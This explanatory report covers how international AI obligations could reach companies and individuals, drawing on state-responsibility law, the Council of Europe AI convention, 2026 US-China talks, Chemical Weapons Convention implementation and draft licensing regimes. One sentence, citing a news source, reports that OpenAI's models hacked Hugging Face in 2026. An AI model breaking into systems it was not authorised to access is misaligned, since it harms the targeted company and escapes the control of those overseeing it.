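# Enforcing international AI obligations against private firms and non-state actors

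## Can an international agreement on AI bind a company or a person?

International obligations on artificial intelligence (AI) are duties that governments accept toward one another about how AI is developed, sold and used. Governments develop little AI themselves. Companies train the most capable models, design the chips and run the data centres, and anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, whose developer has put its trained parameters online. To enforce these obligations, governments therefore have to constrain firms and people who never signed the agreements.

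No treaty in force limits the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Researchers have drafted such treaties, but no state has signed one. The evidence on enforcement therefore comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, the regimes against foreign bribery and money laundering, and US export controls on AI chips. The chip controls are the closest to the subject and are good evidence of how hard AI hardware is to police. But the United States adopted them on its own and they enforce no treaty, so they are poor evidence of how states would behave under a shared obligation.

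A treaty binds the states that join it, and a company cannot join. Its obligations ordinarily apply to companies through national law. States first agree on a duty, such as preventing anyone from training models above a certain size without a licence. Each state then passes implementing legislation, which turns that duty into rules for the people and companies under its jurisdiction. Companies then owe a legal duty under national law, which national regulators, prosecutors and courts enforce. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way. How far national law may apply to conduct abroad is a separate question.

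The weak point is the middle step, in which the state passes a law to carry out the treaty. If a state joins the treaty but never passes the law, a company there can train the forbidden model without committing an offence. The other parties then have a complaint against the state but not against the company. The government can't use a reluctant parliament as an excuse, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, doesn't allow a state to justify breaking a treaty by citing its domestic law.

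### When a state answers for private conduct

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of lawyers that codifies international law, set out the rules on whose conduct counts as a state's own in its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The UN General Assembly took note of the articles in December 2001. They are not a treaty, but lawyers generally regard them as a statement of customary law, which binds states without any signature. Under the articles, the conduct of private people and companies is not the state's conduct, with narrow exceptions.

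Article 4 covers the state's organs, such as ministries, armed forces, courts and regional governments. If a defence ministry's laboratory trains a model that a treaty forbids, the state itself has broken the treaty. Article 5 adds people and companies that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when they act in that capacity. Private firms that guard prisons are a standard example. A company that a government authorised to certify AI models would probably fall under the same rule when it issued certificates, though not when it sold its own products.

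Under Article 8, a private person's conduct counts as a state's if the person acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. This test is hard to meet. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it did not treat the rebels' abuses as American acts, because the evidence did not show that the United States had effective control over the operations in question. Subsidies and government contracts do not make an AI company's conduct the state's, and neither does state ownership alone.

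Finally, under article 11, a state becomes responsible for private conduct if it later acknowledges and adopts it. The usual example is the 1979 seizure of the US embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice held in 1980 that the militants' initial attack was not an act of Iran, but that the occupation became one once Iran's leaders had endorsed it and decided to prolong it.

The same judgment shows the other way a state can be at fault. Iran had a duty to protect the embassy, and its authorities knew of the danger but did nothing. Iran was responsible for that failure from the first day, even while the attack was still the work of private people. Under this standard, which lawyers call due diligence, a state must take reasonable steps to stop private actors under its control from causing a prohibited result. It breaches the duty by failing to take those steps, and the result alone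 does not prove a breach.

What a state can reasonably be expected to do depends on what it knew, what it could have done and how dangerous the activity is. The most useful precedent for AI is a 2011 advisory opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, on what states owe when they sponsor private companies to explore the deep seabed for minerals. The Chamber said that a sponsoring state must adopt laws and administrative measures and enforce them. The standard is stricter for riskier activities and can rise as knowledge improves. A state that has done all this is not liable for damage its contractor causes by breaking the rules, and the Chamber accepted that some damage might therefore go uncompensated. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, finding that a state can be responsible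 for failing to regulate private companies' greenhouse gas emissions, even though the emissions are not its own act.

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) mentions that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in the summer of 2026. If the victim had been a foreign ministry, its government could hold the United States responsible for the intrusion itself only by showing that American officials had ordered, controlled or later adopted it. Otherwise, it would have to show that they knew or should have known of the danger and failed to take steps that a reasonable government would have taken. This second argument would be hard to win because no treaty specifies those steps.

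A treaty can set a stricter rule than due diligence. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each party internationally responsible for its national activities in space, whether government agencies or private entities carry them out, and requires the state to authorise and continually supervise the private ones. Under an AI treaty on that model, a complaining state would have to prove only that the company did what the treaty forbids, not that the government failed to take reasonable care. Governments would have a strong motive to watch their developers closely, but also a strong motive not to sign, since few could promise that no company or hobbyist on their territory would ever break the rule. A due diligence rule is easier for governments to accept but harder to enforce, particularly when the best evidence of what a government knew is in its own files.

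In both designs, states are responsible to other states, and the company owes nothing under these rules. The state at fault must stop the breach and make reparation to the states it has injured.

### Whether a court can apply the treaty itself

Some countries let their courts apply certain treaties without a separate statute. The Dutch constitution gives effect to treaty provisions whose content can bind everyone, and ranks them above ordinary statutes. In Britain, a treaty doesn't change anyone's rights or duties under domestic law until Parliament legislates. United States courts apply a treaty directly only if it is "self-executing", meaning it was made to operate as domestic law from the start.

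In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had to review the convictions of 51 Mexican citizens. Officials had failed to tell most of them that they had a right to contact their consulate. One of the 51, José Medellín, asked the Texas courts for that review. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court agreed that the country had an international obligation but refused to enforce it because no statute had made it domestic law, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

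An AI treaty would be hard for courts to apply directly in almost any country. Its central clauses would most likely begin with "each party shall prohibit" or "each party shall ensure", and a judge cannot convict a company under a clause addressed to governments. Criminal courts also need a defined offence and a penalty, which treaties usually leave to national law.

A treaty without direct effect can still affect how courts interpret domestic law. American courts have held since 1804 that they should not read a statute to conflict with international law if another reading is possible, and courts elsewhere follow similar rules. If an existing export or product-safety law were ambiguous, a court could choose the reading consistent with an AI treaty, but it could not use the treaty to create an offence that the legislature had not enacted.

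The European Union is an important special case for AI. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* that an EU regulation needs no national implementing law and automatically binds everyone who operates in the single market, including private companies. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is such a regulation. An agreement between states can therefore bind companies directly, provided that the states have first created common institutions that can make laws for companies. No global body has this power over AI. The AI recommendations of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, have wide backing, but Golpayegani and colleagues note that they address governments and are not legally binding.

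### Crimes for which people answer directly

Individuals are criminally liable under international law itself for four crimes, even where domestic law allows them: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. The Nuremberg tribunal explained in 1946 that such crimes are "committed by men, not by abstract entities". Business people have been among the defendants. That same year, a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch, who owned a pest-control firm, and his deputy to death for supplying the poison gas Zyklon B to concentration camps while knowing how the SS used it.

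Under that precedent, an executive or engineer who knowingly supplied an AI system for a campaign of extermination could face trial. Training a model without a licence is not close to any recognised international crime, and states have been slow to recognise new ones. An AI treaty could oblige its parties to make unlicensed training a crime, but national courts would try the cases.

Companies are even harder to prosecute under international law than individuals. Article 25 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, limits the court's jurisdiction to natural persons. France proposed including companies during the 1998 negotiations, but the proposal failed, partly because many legal systems did not then recognise corporate crime. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon convicted a media company of contempt of court in 2016 and fined it €6,000. The case is a weak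 precedent because the tribunal was protecting its own proceedings and has since closed.

### The Council of Europe convention

One binding treaty on AI exists on paper, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. The treaty addresses the effect of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit how capable a model may be or how much computing power a developer may use.

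Each party to the convention must apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a welfare agency's software. For all other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a manner that fits the treaty's purpose. It can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it will do. According to the explanatory report issued with the text (Council of Europe, 2024), a party that chooses the second option is still bound to act, but this does not necessarily require new legislation and may include voluntary measures. A party could therefore comply without placing any legal duty on the companies in its territory.

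*Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, an account by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), reports that the Council's Parliamentary Assembly urged member states to recognise the convention's full applicability to private actors when they ratify it. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty on Overheid.nl, lists declarations from three signatories. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will apply them through the AI Act, so the convention adds no new obligations for companies in the EU. The Act already bound them and would still bind them if the convention failed.

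For frontier AI, the exemptions matter more than the choice over private actors. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. The explanatory report says this holds whatever type of entity is involved, so a private laboratory working for an intelligence service can be exempt. A dual-use system is still covered for intended uses unrelated to national security. The convention excludes national defence entirely. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer could therefore train a very dangerous model and keep it for internal use without clearly coming under the convention. If the developer later released the model, it would in principle have to comply, including in its design and development.

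The text provides for only light enforcement, with no international inspectors and no penalties. Each party reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, and sets up an independent mechanism at home to oversee compliance. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

The convention is also not in force. As of 23 October 2026, Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the EU, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect more than three months after that condition is met. If the other four had all arrived in December 2026, it would have taken effect on 1 April 2027. China has not signed. Because it took no part in the negotiations,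 it could join only by invitation after the convention enters into force, with the consent of every existing party.

### The US-China talks of 2026

The United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, have begun talks on AI, and their agreements so far concern governments. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI between the two countries. Roytburg reported Bessent as saying that the United States had proposed a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents that bear on national security. A summit in Washington followed later that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments. Both announce a bilateral channel for incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks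 and benefits", with the next exchange due by or in November. The White House text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

Neither passage mentions companies. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said in November that Trump and Xi Jinping had reached a further understanding when they met in Shenzhen. They agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. This understanding concerns armed forces and, again, places no obligations on companies.

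The incident channel could still lead to duties on firms. Many serious incidents would begin inside a company, and a government can pass on only what it knows. For the channel to work, each side would sooner or later need a domestic rule requiring developers to report incidents. The international understanding would then reach private actors through national law, as such agreements usually do. Some of the companies are asking for similar measures. Roytburg reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared incident reporting at the UN Security Council in September, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. But Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and wrote two days later, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the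 Department of Justice. Under that approach, the department would enforce national law without any international duty to do so.

### Which private actors are at issue

"Private actors" covers people and organisations with little in common, so a rule that works on one may not work on another. The table sorts them by their role in AI and by what a government can get hold of. Compute here means the processing power used to train or run AI.

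| Actor | Part in AI | What a government can get hold of |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Train models and decide whether to release them | Offices, staff, revenue and data centres, usually in a known home country |
| Chip makers | Design and produce the hardware | Few firms, large factories, sales records |
| Resellers | Sell chips and servers on, often across borders | Licences and accounts; the trail weakens with each sale |
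| Cloud providers | Rent out compute | Data centres and customer records |
| Cloud customers | Train or run models on rented machines, perhaps from another country | Mostly what the provider knows about them |
| Brokers | Arrange purchases and shipments, sometimes through shell companies | Individuals, bank accounts and freight documents, often in third countries |
| Individual researchers | Carry know-how; adapt open-weight models | Residence, employment, nationality |
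| Criminal and armed groups | Steal, buy or misuse models | Members and assets, where police can reach them |

A due diligence duty is most effective when the actor is large and easy to see. A large developer has customers, investors and a headquarters, so it has much to lose by ignoring a licensing law, and its home government could hardly claim not to know about a training run that fills a data centre. A broker who makes a living from evasion has fewer such ties and can move to another country, where the government may not know that he exists. Open-weight models raise a different difficulty, because once the files are public, a government can still punish the developer but cannot recall the copies.

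Armed groups are a partial exception to the rule that treaties bind only states. Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions sets minimum rules for "each Party to the conflict" in a civil war, and international lawyers agree that these bind rebels as well as governments, though rebels cannot sign the conventions. An AI treaty could copy this wording, but armed groups might not comply, since a group already at war with its government has little to fear from that government's AI regulator.

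## How did the Chemical Weapons Convention reach companies and individuals?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best working example of a treaty whose parties have applied a ban to private industry. It took effect in April 1997 and has 193 parties, which is almost every country. In Article I, governments promise never to develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. But the ingredients of many of these weapons also go into pesticides, dyes, plastics and medicines, and most of the factories that handle them belong to companies. Article VII requires governments to apply the ban to those companies and their staff through criminal law, and Article VI requires them to regulate the industry.

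### What each government has to prohibit

Article VII requires each party to forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the treaty forbids states to do, and to back the prohibition with criminal penalties. Each party must also apply those penalties to its own nationals wherever they act. A Belgian chemist who helps to make nerve gas in a country with no law against it still commits a crime under Belgian law. The duty to cover acts abroad applies only to "natural persons", so a party may choose to prosecute its companies for what they do abroad but does not have to.

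The parties must also give each other legal assistance, such as sending a supplier's records to a foreign prosecutor. Each names a national authority, an office that collects information from industry and deals with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's agency in The Hague. The OPCW cannot prosecute anyone. Its standing mandate to identify the perpetrators of attacks covers only Syria, and elsewhere its member states decide case by case whether it should do so. The OPCW's head reminded governments in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that Article VII therefore requires them to be able to investigate alleged attacks themselves.

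The treaty defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts unless its holder intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, medicine or research, and holds a type and quantity that fit that use. The ban therefore covers substances the treaty does not list. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. The treaty does not list it. The Director-General replied that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people is a chemical weapon under the treaty, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory.

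### How the schedules bring in ordinary factories

To enforce a criminal ban, regulators need to know who holds the chemicals. *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from VERTIC, a London group that helps governments draft such laws, explains that Article VI also obliges states to ensure that toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients for making them, are used only for peaceful purposes. States therefore have to regulate and oversee the businesses that handle them. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. A fourth category covers large plants that make other organic chemicals, because they might be able to switch to making weapons.

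| Category | Examples | When a plant must declare | Sales to countries outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | Above 100 grams a year for research or medical use | Banned |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in dyes and inks and to make mustard gas | Above 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Banned since 2000, except for weak mixtures and some consumer goods |
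| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Above 30 tonnes a year | Only with an assurance of peaceful use from the buyer's government |
| Other organic chemicals | Many bulk industrial products | Above 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | No limit under the treaty |

Companies declare their activities to the national authority, which passes the information to the OPCW. The OPCW then sends inspectors to some of the declared plants.

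The trade limits gave companies a reason to want their governments to join the treaty. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the American chemical industry's trade association lobbied in favor and warned that staying out could cost up to $600 million a year in exports. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are now the only countries that have not joined.

### A year at a British chemical company

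Britain passed its Chemical Weapons Act in 1996, before the treaty took effect. Anyone who uses, makes or possesses a chemical weapon can go to prison for life. The offence extends to British companies abroad as well as British nationals, which is more than Article VII requires. For an ordinary business, the Act mostly involves paperwork. The UK National Authority, which runs the system, deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

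A hypothetical dye company in Yorkshire uses 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year and makes 500 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals. Early each year, it reports what it made, used, imported and exported in the previous year through the authority's secure database. The authority combines these figures with those from other companies and must send the result to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year they cover. In 2025, it did so on 18 March. The company would have to report even a few kilograms of thiodiglycol, because Britain sets no minimum quantity for the national totals it compiles for Schedules 2 and 3. In 2025, 253 organisations supplied figures for those totals.

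In the autumn, the company files a forecast of its thiodiglycol use for the coming year. Britain must send its forecasts for Schedules 2 and 3 to the OPCW at least 60 days before the year begins, and it sent its forecasts for 2026 on 23 September 2025. If the company's laboratory wanted to study a Schedule 1 chemical, perhaps to test an antidote, it would normally need a licence first. The government issued these licences to 11 organisations in 2025, and only two of them could produce the chemicals.

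OPCW inspectors can visit at any time of year. For a plant that uses Schedule 2 chemicals, they must give the government at least 48 hours' notice and can stay for up to 96 hours. For plants in the two lower categories, the notice is 120 hours and the visit lasts one day. The inspectors compare the plant and its records with the declaration, look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals and sometimes take samples. The Act requires the company to let them in. A company that ignores a request for information without a reasonable excuse faces a fine, and anyone who knowingly gives false information can go to prison for up to two years.

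Inspections are rare. In 2025, nine British organisations declared Schedule 2 activities, none declared Schedule 3 production and 66 declared large-scale production of other organic chemicals, down from 153 in 1998. The OPCW carried out five inspections in Britain that year, three at plants making other organic chemicals and two at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory. In 2024 it inspected six of the 69 organisations that declared other organic chemicals. At these rates, the OPCW would inspect each of these producers about once every 12 to 22 years. The department reported that the 2025 inspections left no unresolved issues.

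Routine inspections also depend on companies coming forward, because they cover only declared sites. The treaty allows any party to demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory, but no party did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Catching a company that hides its work altogether is mainly the job of its own country's police, customs officers and intelligence services.

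### How many governments passed the laws

Many governments have been slow to pass the laws that apply the convention to companies and individuals. In 2013 the parties agreed on seven "initial measures", the minimum for a country with no chemical weapons and no plants to declare. These are definitions, controls on listed chemicals, prohibitions, penalties, jurisdiction over nationals abroad, a power to issue regulations, and a national authority.

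By 31 July 2025, 166 of the 193 parties had reported some implementing legislation and 130 had covered all seven measures, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Each figure was two higher than a year earlier. The table also includes figures from earlier editions of this annual report: OPCW (2019) for 2017 and 2019, OPCW (2021) for 2021 and OPCW (2022) for 2022.

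| Year | Some or all measures in law | All initial measures in law | No law, or no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 142 | 107 | 47 |
| 2017 | 153 | 122 | 39 |
| 2019 | 160 | 119 | 33 |
| 2021 | 158 | 118 | 35 |
| 2022 | 158 | 122 | 35 |
| 2024 | 164 | 128 | 29 |
| 2025 | 166 | 130 | 27 |

The effort to close the gap began in October 2003, six years after the treaty took effect, when the parties adopted an action plan. Only about a third of them then reported having laws that covered all the key areas, according to *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025). The share is now two-thirds. The comparison is rough because the parties changed the criteria in 2013, but it suggests that two decades of reminders, model texts and drafting help made a difference.

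Progress also stalled for long stretches. The number of parties with complete laws was the same in 2022 as in 2017. It dipped in between, though part of the dip may be due to faulty reporting. The OPCW relies on governments' own reports, and some governments reported less legislation than in earlier years, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping.

The gaps vary by region. All 23 parties in Eastern Europe have complete laws, against 25 of 52 in Africa and 18 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. In the Western group, only Andorra, Iceland and San Marino lack them. Governments have done best on the core of the criminal law, with 153 fully enacting the basic prohibitions and 150 the penalties for breaking them. Only 132 fully extend their criminal law to their nationals abroad, so dozens of countries might be unable to prosecute a citizen who helped a weapons programme elsewhere.

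According to the OPCW, some countries have been slow to pass laws implementing the treaty because other business comes first, elections replace the officials who understood the subject, ministries fail to coordinate, and a few governments have nobody who can draft the law. It doesn't list open opposition to the treaty as a reason. A country with hardly any chemical industry also has little reason to hurry. Of the 27 parties without a reported law, 25 had told the OPCW of a draft, but some drafts have sat untouched for years, and the Gambia, Niger and Somalia have abandoned theirs and plan to start again. Only nine of the 27 answered the OPCW's 2025 request for an update.

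How much these gaps matter depends on the country. A state with no chemical plants has no production to declare, but a broker there can still arrange a sale between two other countries. This is one reason the UN Security Council's Resolution 1540 separately requires every state to have laws against supplying such weapons to non-state actors. A few countries with relevant industry also have gaps. Kenya had no reported implementing law in July 2025, although it had declared chemical plants to the OPCW that March. Officials can evidently gather some information without a statute, but they would have little legal power to compel a company that refused to answer.

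Even countries with laws often file their declarations late. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 90 parties that declared relevant chemical activities for 2024. Of these, 21 missed the 31 March 2025 deadline, and Kuwait filed almost a year late. A company may comply with its national law and still be missing from the international record because its government has not filed.

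National law helps even less when the government itself is the offender. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 under Bashar al-Assad and appointed a national authority, but the OPCW later concluded that his government had withheld information on the extent of its chemical weapons programme. In March 2026, more than a year after Assad fell, 19 of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised about Syria's declarations were still open.

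International inspection has also become harder to pay for. The OPCW used to plan 241 industry inspections a year but cut the number during the pandemic and planned only 200 in 2025. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) called for a return to 241. The OPCW's finances have since worsened. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported in November that the agency was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. The OPCW's new head told staff that operational activities would pause in December.

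### Bond v. United States

Legislatures often implement a treaty by copying its wording into a statute. The United States did this for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, and the statute led to an odd Supreme Court case, *Bond v. United States* (2014).

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her close friend Myrlinda Haynes was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer, bought a second chemical on Amazon, and over several months spread them on Haynes's car door, letterbox and door handle. Haynes suffered a minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water. Local police did little, but postal inspectors installed cameras and caught Bond. Federal prosecutors charged her with stealing mail and with two counts of possessing and using a chemical weapon. The weapons charges fitted the statute's wording, which covers any chemical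 that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm unless it serves a peaceful purpose. Bond was sentenced to six years in prison.

All nine justices agreed that the chemical weapons convictions could not stand. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six of them that courts should not read a federal law to cover local crimes that the states normally prosecute unless Congress has clearly said so. He found that it had not, and warned that the government's reading would turn the act into "a massive federal anti-poisoning regime". The other three thought the act plainly covered what Bond had done, but that Congress had no power to pass a law reaching that far.

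The ruling did little damage to the treaty. Pennsylvania could have prosecuted Bond for assault, and federal prosecutors can still use the act in serious cases. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Todd Fries, an Arizona man who had released chlorine gas outside a former customer's home and forced the neighbours to evacuate. But the act now applies more narrowly than its wording suggests, and it is unclear how serious an attack has to be before it applies.

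An AI law could run into the same problem. If a treaty forbade anyone to "assist" in developing a dangerous system and a legislature copied the phrase, prosecutors might charge a student who had adapted a small model. A court that found this absurd might then narrow the whole offence in a way that also helped more serious defendants. The legislature could guard against this by defining the minor cases and excluding them itself.

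The case also exposed a difficulty for federal countries, where the national government signs treaties but the states or provinces control much of the criminal law. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to implement a valid treaty even on matters otherwise left to the states, and the majority in *Bond* chose not to revisit that ruling. In Canada, by contrast, the federal parliament has been unable to implement a treaty on provincial matters without the provinces since a 1937 decision. This difficulty should matter little for the largest AI developers in the United States, because they do business across state lines and Congress can regulate interstate commerce without relying on a treaty. A federal offence that covered one person's misuse of a model against a neighbour would be more open to challenge.

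### What carries over to AI

The Convention's sequence, from treaty to national law to declarations and spot checks, would work for AI. Its purpose-based ban is also worth copying. Governments could make it a crime for anyone to use AI to build a biological weapon, whatever the size of the model, while requiring declarations only from developers and data centres above a certain amount of compute. Hobbyists would be subject to the criminal law without having to file forms. Parties to an AI treaty could also agree to sell advanced chips only to one another, as parties to the Convention already do with Schedule 2 chemicals. The US chip controls are unilateral, so they do not show whether a group of states would keep to such an agreement.

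Compliance would be harder to check for AI than for chemicals. A chemical plant has tanks, pipes and deliveries, and inspectors can compare what went in with what came out. A trained model is a set of files that someone can copy and send abroad while keeping the original. The closest equivalent to a chemical plant is a data centre, which is large, uses a lot of electricity and contains hardware that inspectors can count. But the same chips can train a forbidden model one month and answer customers' questions the next, leaving no residue to sample. Inspectors would need trustworthy records of what the chips had done, and the chemical treaty offers little guidance on how to get them.

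AI would also be difficult to put on a list. Sarin is the same molecule it was in 1997, but a limit based on compute goes out of date as developers learn to get the same ability from less compute, so the parties would have to revise it often. The chemical treaty's record on revision is poor. Its parties first changed the schedules in November 2019, when they added the Novichok nerve agents after the 2018 poisonings in Salisbury, England. The change bound every party from June 2020, but five years later the OPCW could confirm that it had taken effect in the national law of only 82 of the 193. Some of these countries needed no amendment, for example because their law refers to the treaty's own list. An AI treaty would need that kind of automatic updating from the start, and some legislatures would object to handing over the power to change national law.

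The biggest difference may be that chemical companies helped to write the rules. During the 1980s, their trade associations advised the negotiators, and companies opened plants for trial inspections. In 1989 industry representatives met officials from more than 60 countries in Canberra to discuss the treaty. The companies wanted to protect trade secrets, and the final text contains a long annex on confidentiality. The US Senate wanted more protection and insisted that no sample taken in the United States leave the country for analysis. AI developers would probably want at least as much protection for their models' parameters, which a thief could use immediately.

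Chemical companies could support the treaty without losing much business because hardly any of them sold chemical weapons. It required some paperwork and an occasional inspection, and it protected their exports and reputation. A limit on frontier AI, however, would restrict the main product of the companies it applied to. AI developers may well help design incident reporting, which some of them already support, but they would probably help much less with a cap on training.

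## What would a national law implementing an AI treaty have to contain?

A national law implementing an AI treaty would have to define the activity it forbids or licenses, name an office to grant the licences, and require chips and large data centres to be registered. It would have to make developers and cloud providers report to that office and give inspectors the power to check their reports. It would also have to protect trade secrets and whistleblowers, set penalties, and let officials share evidence with other countries.

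Two proposals are detailed enough to compare. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. The treaty would halt frontier development, perhaps for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) would let development continue under supervision, with a system modelled partly on the nuclear inspection agency (the IAEA) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the NPT). Each country would regulate its own developers, an international agency would check the results, and members of a "Secure Chips Agreement" would sell large quantities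 of advanced chips only to countries that passed.

### Defining the licensed activity

A court can't convict anyone of training "dangerous AI" unless the law defines the term. Both proposals use compute as a proxy for danger. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

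One proposed treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a very low threshold that some developers had already passed by 2025, and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Belfield uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in a 2023 US executive order, and expects it to rise so that only a few frontier systems ever need scrutiny.

The law needs to define training as carefully as it sets the compute limit. If it covered only a model's initial training, a developer could stop just short of the limit and call the rest "tuning". Scher and colleagues therefore define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They add a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models, since between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and many are free to download. Chips also work faster with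 less precise numbers, so the draft specifies how to count operations in each number format.

The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Governments can accept that presumption among themselves, but it would be unsuitable for a criminal statute because a defendant could fairly object that it assumes his intent. It would be simpler to make unlicensed training an offence whatever its purpose, with exemptions, which the draft also allows, for work such as medical AI.

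### The licensing office and its registers

Belfield would introduce licensing in stages. Developers would first notify the government of a planned frontier training run. Later they would also submit a risk assessment, much as the builder of a nuclear plant must argue that the plant is acceptably safe. Eventually they might need approval before starting a run, as rocket operators do before a launch.

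Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, a government would report every run above 10^22 FLOP to the coalition's technical body in advance and give its staff supervised access to the code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing on site, so an official from either country could stop a run by a company from the other. The implementing law would have to make that foreign consent a condition of the domestic licence, and it is hard to imagine Congress agreeing to this soon.

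An office without enough technical staff would either approve everything or delay everything. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposed American approval scheme that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would run. It adds that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

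The office would also need to know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues would require a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a data-centre chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in these clusters, and would update the list at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require approval and two weeks' notice. Large data centres could stay in private hands, but owners of small clusters might have to move them into a monitored building and use them remotely. The Constitution would require the US government to pay compensation for any property it took for this purpose.

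Belfield's register is less demanding and could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Sellers and resellers would record each transfer, and if a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible for it. This would give every company in the chain a reason to check its buyers. But the register would miss more small buyers than the rival scheme, at least at first.

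### Inspection, secrets and penalties

The law would need to provide for checking declarations. Scher and colleagues propose continuous monitoring of registered clusters through resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of electricity use. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it produces the same result. Belfield would begin with anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres and later let auditors examine randomly chosen chips for tampering.

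Companies will worry that inspections could expose their trade secrets. Belfield recalls that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied for this reason in the 1990s against an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues would bar inspectors from taking data or storage devices away from a training site and would log their access to sensitive data. A national law would also have to penalize officials who leak company information. It would have to let the government give some of that information to foreign inspectors, which ordinary confidentiality rules might forbid.

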